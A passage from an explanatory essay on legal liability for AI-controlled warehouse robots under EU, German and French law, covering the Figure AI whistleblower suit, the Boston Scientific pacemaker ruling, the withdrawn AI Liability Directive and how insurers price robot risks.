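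Advertising could matter in both systems. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Under the Directive, such a video would count as part of the product's presentation.

### The Figure AI whistleblower suit

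A robot's safety can become the subject of a lawsuit even if nobody has been injured. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it was in a hurry to bring a humanoid to market.

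In the complaint, as summarised by the law firm DDG, Gruendel says he warned senior managers in writing about the force of the robots and the end of work on safety certification, and recommended a certified emergency stop. On 2 September 2025 Figure told him that it was ending his employment because of a "change in direction". KMJournal reports that a Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were false. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed.

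The suit is about employment, so even a win for Gruendel would not establish that a Figure robot was defective. It is more useful as an example of the documents a robot company may hold. In the crate case, an engineer's memo about the hidden back edge could defeat the state-of-the-art defence and support a separate claim for negligence.

### From pacemakers to robot fleets

The European ruling closest to the problem of a shared evaluator is *Boston Scientific* (joined cases C-503/13 and C-504/13), in which the Court of Justice had to decide whether a heart device can be defective merely because others of its kind are unreliable. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* sets out the facts. Two patients in Germany received pacemakers around the turn of the millennium. Five years later, the manufacturer issued an urgent safety warning, and surgeons replaced both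 devices. The patients' insurer sued the importer for the costs. It relied on expert evidence that this model was 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail early, but nobody had established whether these two pacemakers were faulty.

If 1 normal pacemaker in 1,000 failed early, 17 to 20 in every 1,000 of the suspect model would do so, and at least 980 would work properly. The Court nevertheless ruled in March 2015 that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any of them as defective without proof of a fault in that unit. In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety* notes that the Court linked this to a fair division of the risks of modern technology. The importer also had to pay for replacement surgery if it was necessary to restore the expected level of safety.

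Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, argues that it covers only products with an abnormal potential for damage, whose vulnerable users are entitled to a high standard of safety. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015), in *Can a normally functioning medical device be a defective product?*, also think the decision covers only life-sustaining medical devices, but they ask whether national courts will extend it. The law firm Michelmores reports that some commentators would apply the ruling to vehicles and safety equipment.

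The new Directive does not settle this. In recital 30, the Council of the European Union and the Parliament mention life-sustaining devices only as an example of especially high-risk products. The Directive's production-series rule also requires a proven defect in another product of the series, whereas the 2015 ruling required only a potential defect. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) applies the recital to AI-based medical devices, where the comparison is easiest.

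A robot that puts heavy crates above a walkway could also create an especially high risk, particularly if its maker sells the evaluator as protection against falling loads. The maker would answer that the worker does not depend on the robot to stay alive, and that the warehouse can switch it off without surgery. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second seems less important once an injury has happened.

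The worker may not need this special rule, however. Some of the pacemakers might have been faulty and others sound, but copies of an evaluator are identical. An expert can therefore prove the defect in the ordinary way, by demonstrating the fault on one copy and showing that the injured worker's robot ran the same version.

Robots with the same evaluator can differ in other ways. In a fleet of 200, for example, 120 might have only a front camera while 80 also have a rear camera. If the evaluator approves overhanging crates only when the back edge is out of view, a test on one of the 120 is strong evidence about the other 119 but weak evidence about the 80. A different pass mark or policy could also change the result. A court should therefore compare the whole configuration, including the software version, rather than treat every robot with the same evaluator as one series.

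The ruling does not help workers who have not been hit by a crate. The surgery counted as damage because it was connected with personal injury, but fitting a rear camera to a robot is a repair to the product itself, which Article 6 excludes from compensation.

### Suing the warehouse

A claim against the company using the robot depends on national law and usually requires fault, unless the company has substantially modified the robot or built it itself. Article 4(10)(c) treats a business that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a retailer that develops robots for its own warehouses can be strictly liable.

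Suppose the falling crate hits a customer visiting the warehouse. In Germany, section 823 of the Civil Code makes a person liable for negligently injuring someone, and a business that creates a hazard must take reasonable precautions. The customer would have a strong case if staff had already found two overhanging crates and the manager left the aisle open. If the warehouse had followed the maker's instructions and seen no sign of trouble, it would be hard to show that the company was negligent in not testing the robot's neural network.

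French law is more favourable to the customer. Under Article 1242 of the Civil Code, a person is liable without fault for damage caused by things in their custody. The warehouse has custody of the crate as well as the robot, so the customer could base a claim on the falling crate without addressing the evaluator. The warehouse could escape liability by proving an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside cause, but its own robot's placement of the crate is unlikely to qualify.

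The worker in the crate case is an employee, so workplace accident insurance pays for her treatment and part of her lost income, regardless of fault. In exchange, under section 104 of Book VII of the German Social Code, she can sue her employer for the injury only if the employer caused the accident intentionally or it happened on certain insured journeys. Gross negligence is not enough. The insurance does not cover pain and suffering, so she can claim compensation for that only from someone else, such as the robot maker.

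France also bars ordinary claims against the employer, but makes an exception for "inexcusable fault", which exists if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take the necessary precautions. The worker then receives a higher pension and further compensation, including for pain. If she or a staff representative had reported the risk that later caused the accident, the law treats the fault as established. A written complaint about crates over the aisle could therefore be enough to establish it.

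| Injured person | Claim against a German warehouse | Claim against a French warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting customer | Must prove fault | Need not prove fault if the crate or robot was in the warehouse's custody |
| Employee | Accident insurance pays; no claim for injury even after gross negligence | Accident insurance pays; more compensation after inexcusable fault |

The German accident insurer can recover its costs from the robot maker, because the worker's claim against the maker passes to the insurer to the extent that its benefits cover the same loss. If €60,000 of an €80,000 claim is for treatment and lost income that the insurer has paid, the insurer can claim that part and the worker keeps the claim to the other €20,000, for pain and suffering. If the employer was grossly negligent, the insurer can also seek reimbursement from the employer under section 110, although the worker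 cannot claim against the employer.

The employer's protection complicates the victim's claim when the robot maker is also responsible. In ordinary negligence cases, German courts reduce the claim against an outside company by the share that the protected employer would have borne. If the warehouse was 25% responsible, the robot maker would owe €60,000 instead of €80,000. That reduction is hard to reconcile with Article 13 of the Directive. If the maker must pay in full and cannot recover anything from the warehouse, it also bears the warehouse's share.

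A similar conflict arises if the warehouse company built the robot itself. The Directive gives the employee a claim against the company as manufacturer, but section 104 bars her from suing it as her employer. Article 15 favours the employee because it prohibits national laws from excluding liability under the Directive. But the EU legislator may not have meant a product liability rule to override national accident insurance law, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

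### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, mainly to make fault and causation easier to prove in fault-based claims for harm involving an AI system. It would not have made a warehouse operator liable if the operator had taken proper care.

Article 3 of the proposal would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before a lawsuit if the company had refused a request. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Article 4 contained a presumption about causation. The claimant first had to show that:

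- the defendant was at fault
- the fault had probably influenced the AI system's output
- the output had led to the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output. Suppose the warehouse had ignored an instruction to clean the robot's camera every day, and the evaluator had approved an overhanging crate that then fell on the customer. She would not have had to prove that dirt on the lens caused the evaluator's score of 0.97.

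In the training version of the case, the presumption would have helped the worker less. If the evaluator's supplier had carelessly ignored reports about hidden shelf edges, a court could have presumed that this produced the wrong scores. The worker would still have had to prove that training on those scores caused the policy to push the crate too far, which is the hardest part of her case. The proposal also gave claimants more help in cases involving high-risk systems, so the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" could have affected liability too. It would also have left the German and French limits on employees' claims in place.

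As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, the draft covered some losses that the Product Liability Directive does not. Companies could have used it, including for purely financial losses such as the business the warehouse lost while the aisle was closed. But it would only have made it easier to prove claims that national law already allowed, and German negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss.

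The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Taylor Wessing considers the decision understandable, given the proposal's limited scope. This view is fair for the worker's claim against the robot maker, where the new Product Liability Directive already provides disclosure and presumptions. It is less convincing for a customer who has to prove the warehouse's fault, or for anyone injured by a reward model that is not legally a component.

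### Whether operators should be strictly liable

In October 2020, the European Parliament had asked for stronger rules, with strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, compulsory insurance and a €2 million ceiling on compensation for death or injury. *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* (Singh, 2026) describes a later analysis for the Parliament that also favours strict operator liability with compulsory insurance, because operators are best placed to manage the risks of daily use.

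That reasoning is somewhat persuasive in the crate case. The company running the warehouse decides where people walk, how high the crates go and whether to fit a steel bar behind the shelf. It also profits from the robot. Car owners in Germany are already strictly liable and must have insurance, even though few of them understand how their cars work.

If a forklift driver carelessly leaves a crate overhanging and it injures a customer, German law presumes that the employer chose or supervised the driver badly, unless the employer proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply directly to a robot, because a robot is not a person. Replacing drivers with robots may therefore make it harder for an injured customer to sue the warehouse.

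Opponents of strict liability for the company using the robot can reply that the customer can already claim against the robot maker without proving fault, and that only the maker and its suppliers can correct the evaluator. If both companies were strictly liable, they would probably buy overlapping insurance for the same accident, which would raise costs, especially for small warehouses. If the rule covered only "high-risk" AI, it would also be unclear which robots qualify.

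The case for operator liability is stronger where the victim has no connection with the robot and the maker may be unable to pay. Such liability would help a cyclist or a visitor, but not the warehouse employee, unless the law also changed her employer's protection against claims.

### How insurers price an unknown risk

No insurer appears to have published premiums or claims figures for robots with learned evaluators. In the United States, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, for use from January 2026. Insurers and policyholders could dispute whether these exclusions apply to an evaluator that began as a general vision-language model but returns only a score. Some insurers do sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re, for example, insures losses that occur when an AI model performs worse than its provider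 promised.

CLM, a US association for insurance claims and litigation professionals, expects the difficulty of explaining learned systems to become the central challenge in product liability cases, including those about industrial robots. An Arizona lawyer interviewed by KYMA says state law requires each delivery robot to have at least $100,000 of insurance and a human who monitors it remotely. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, but the Commission's first evaluation of the Directive, due by 9 December 2030, must examine the availability of product liability insurance.

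The missing accident data makes a fair premium hard to calculate. If 1,000 similar robots work for a year without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 injuries per 1,000 robots a year, at the 95% confidence level. At €80,000 per injury:

0.003 × €80,000 = €240 per robot per year

The true cost could also be close to zero. Tests on staged crates would narrow the range, but the insurer would need to know how often such crates occur and how often people are under them.

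One faulty update to shared software can affect a whole fleet. The old directive let Member States cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new Directive removes that option. Insurers can still limit what they pay, and German product liability policies commonly treat claims with the same cause as one event. If 100 people each have injury claims of €80,000 from the same defect and the policy pays at most €5 million per event, €3 million is uninsured.

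The robot maker has to pay that money itself. Agility, whose Digit robots work in nine customer facilities, had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to Claims Journal. It has also raised $500 million from investors. A smaller maker may not have that kind of funding. If the maker became insolvent, the injured people would have to claim against the suppliers of the policy and the evaluator, or rely on a compensation scheme of the kind Article 8(5) permits, if their country had set one up.
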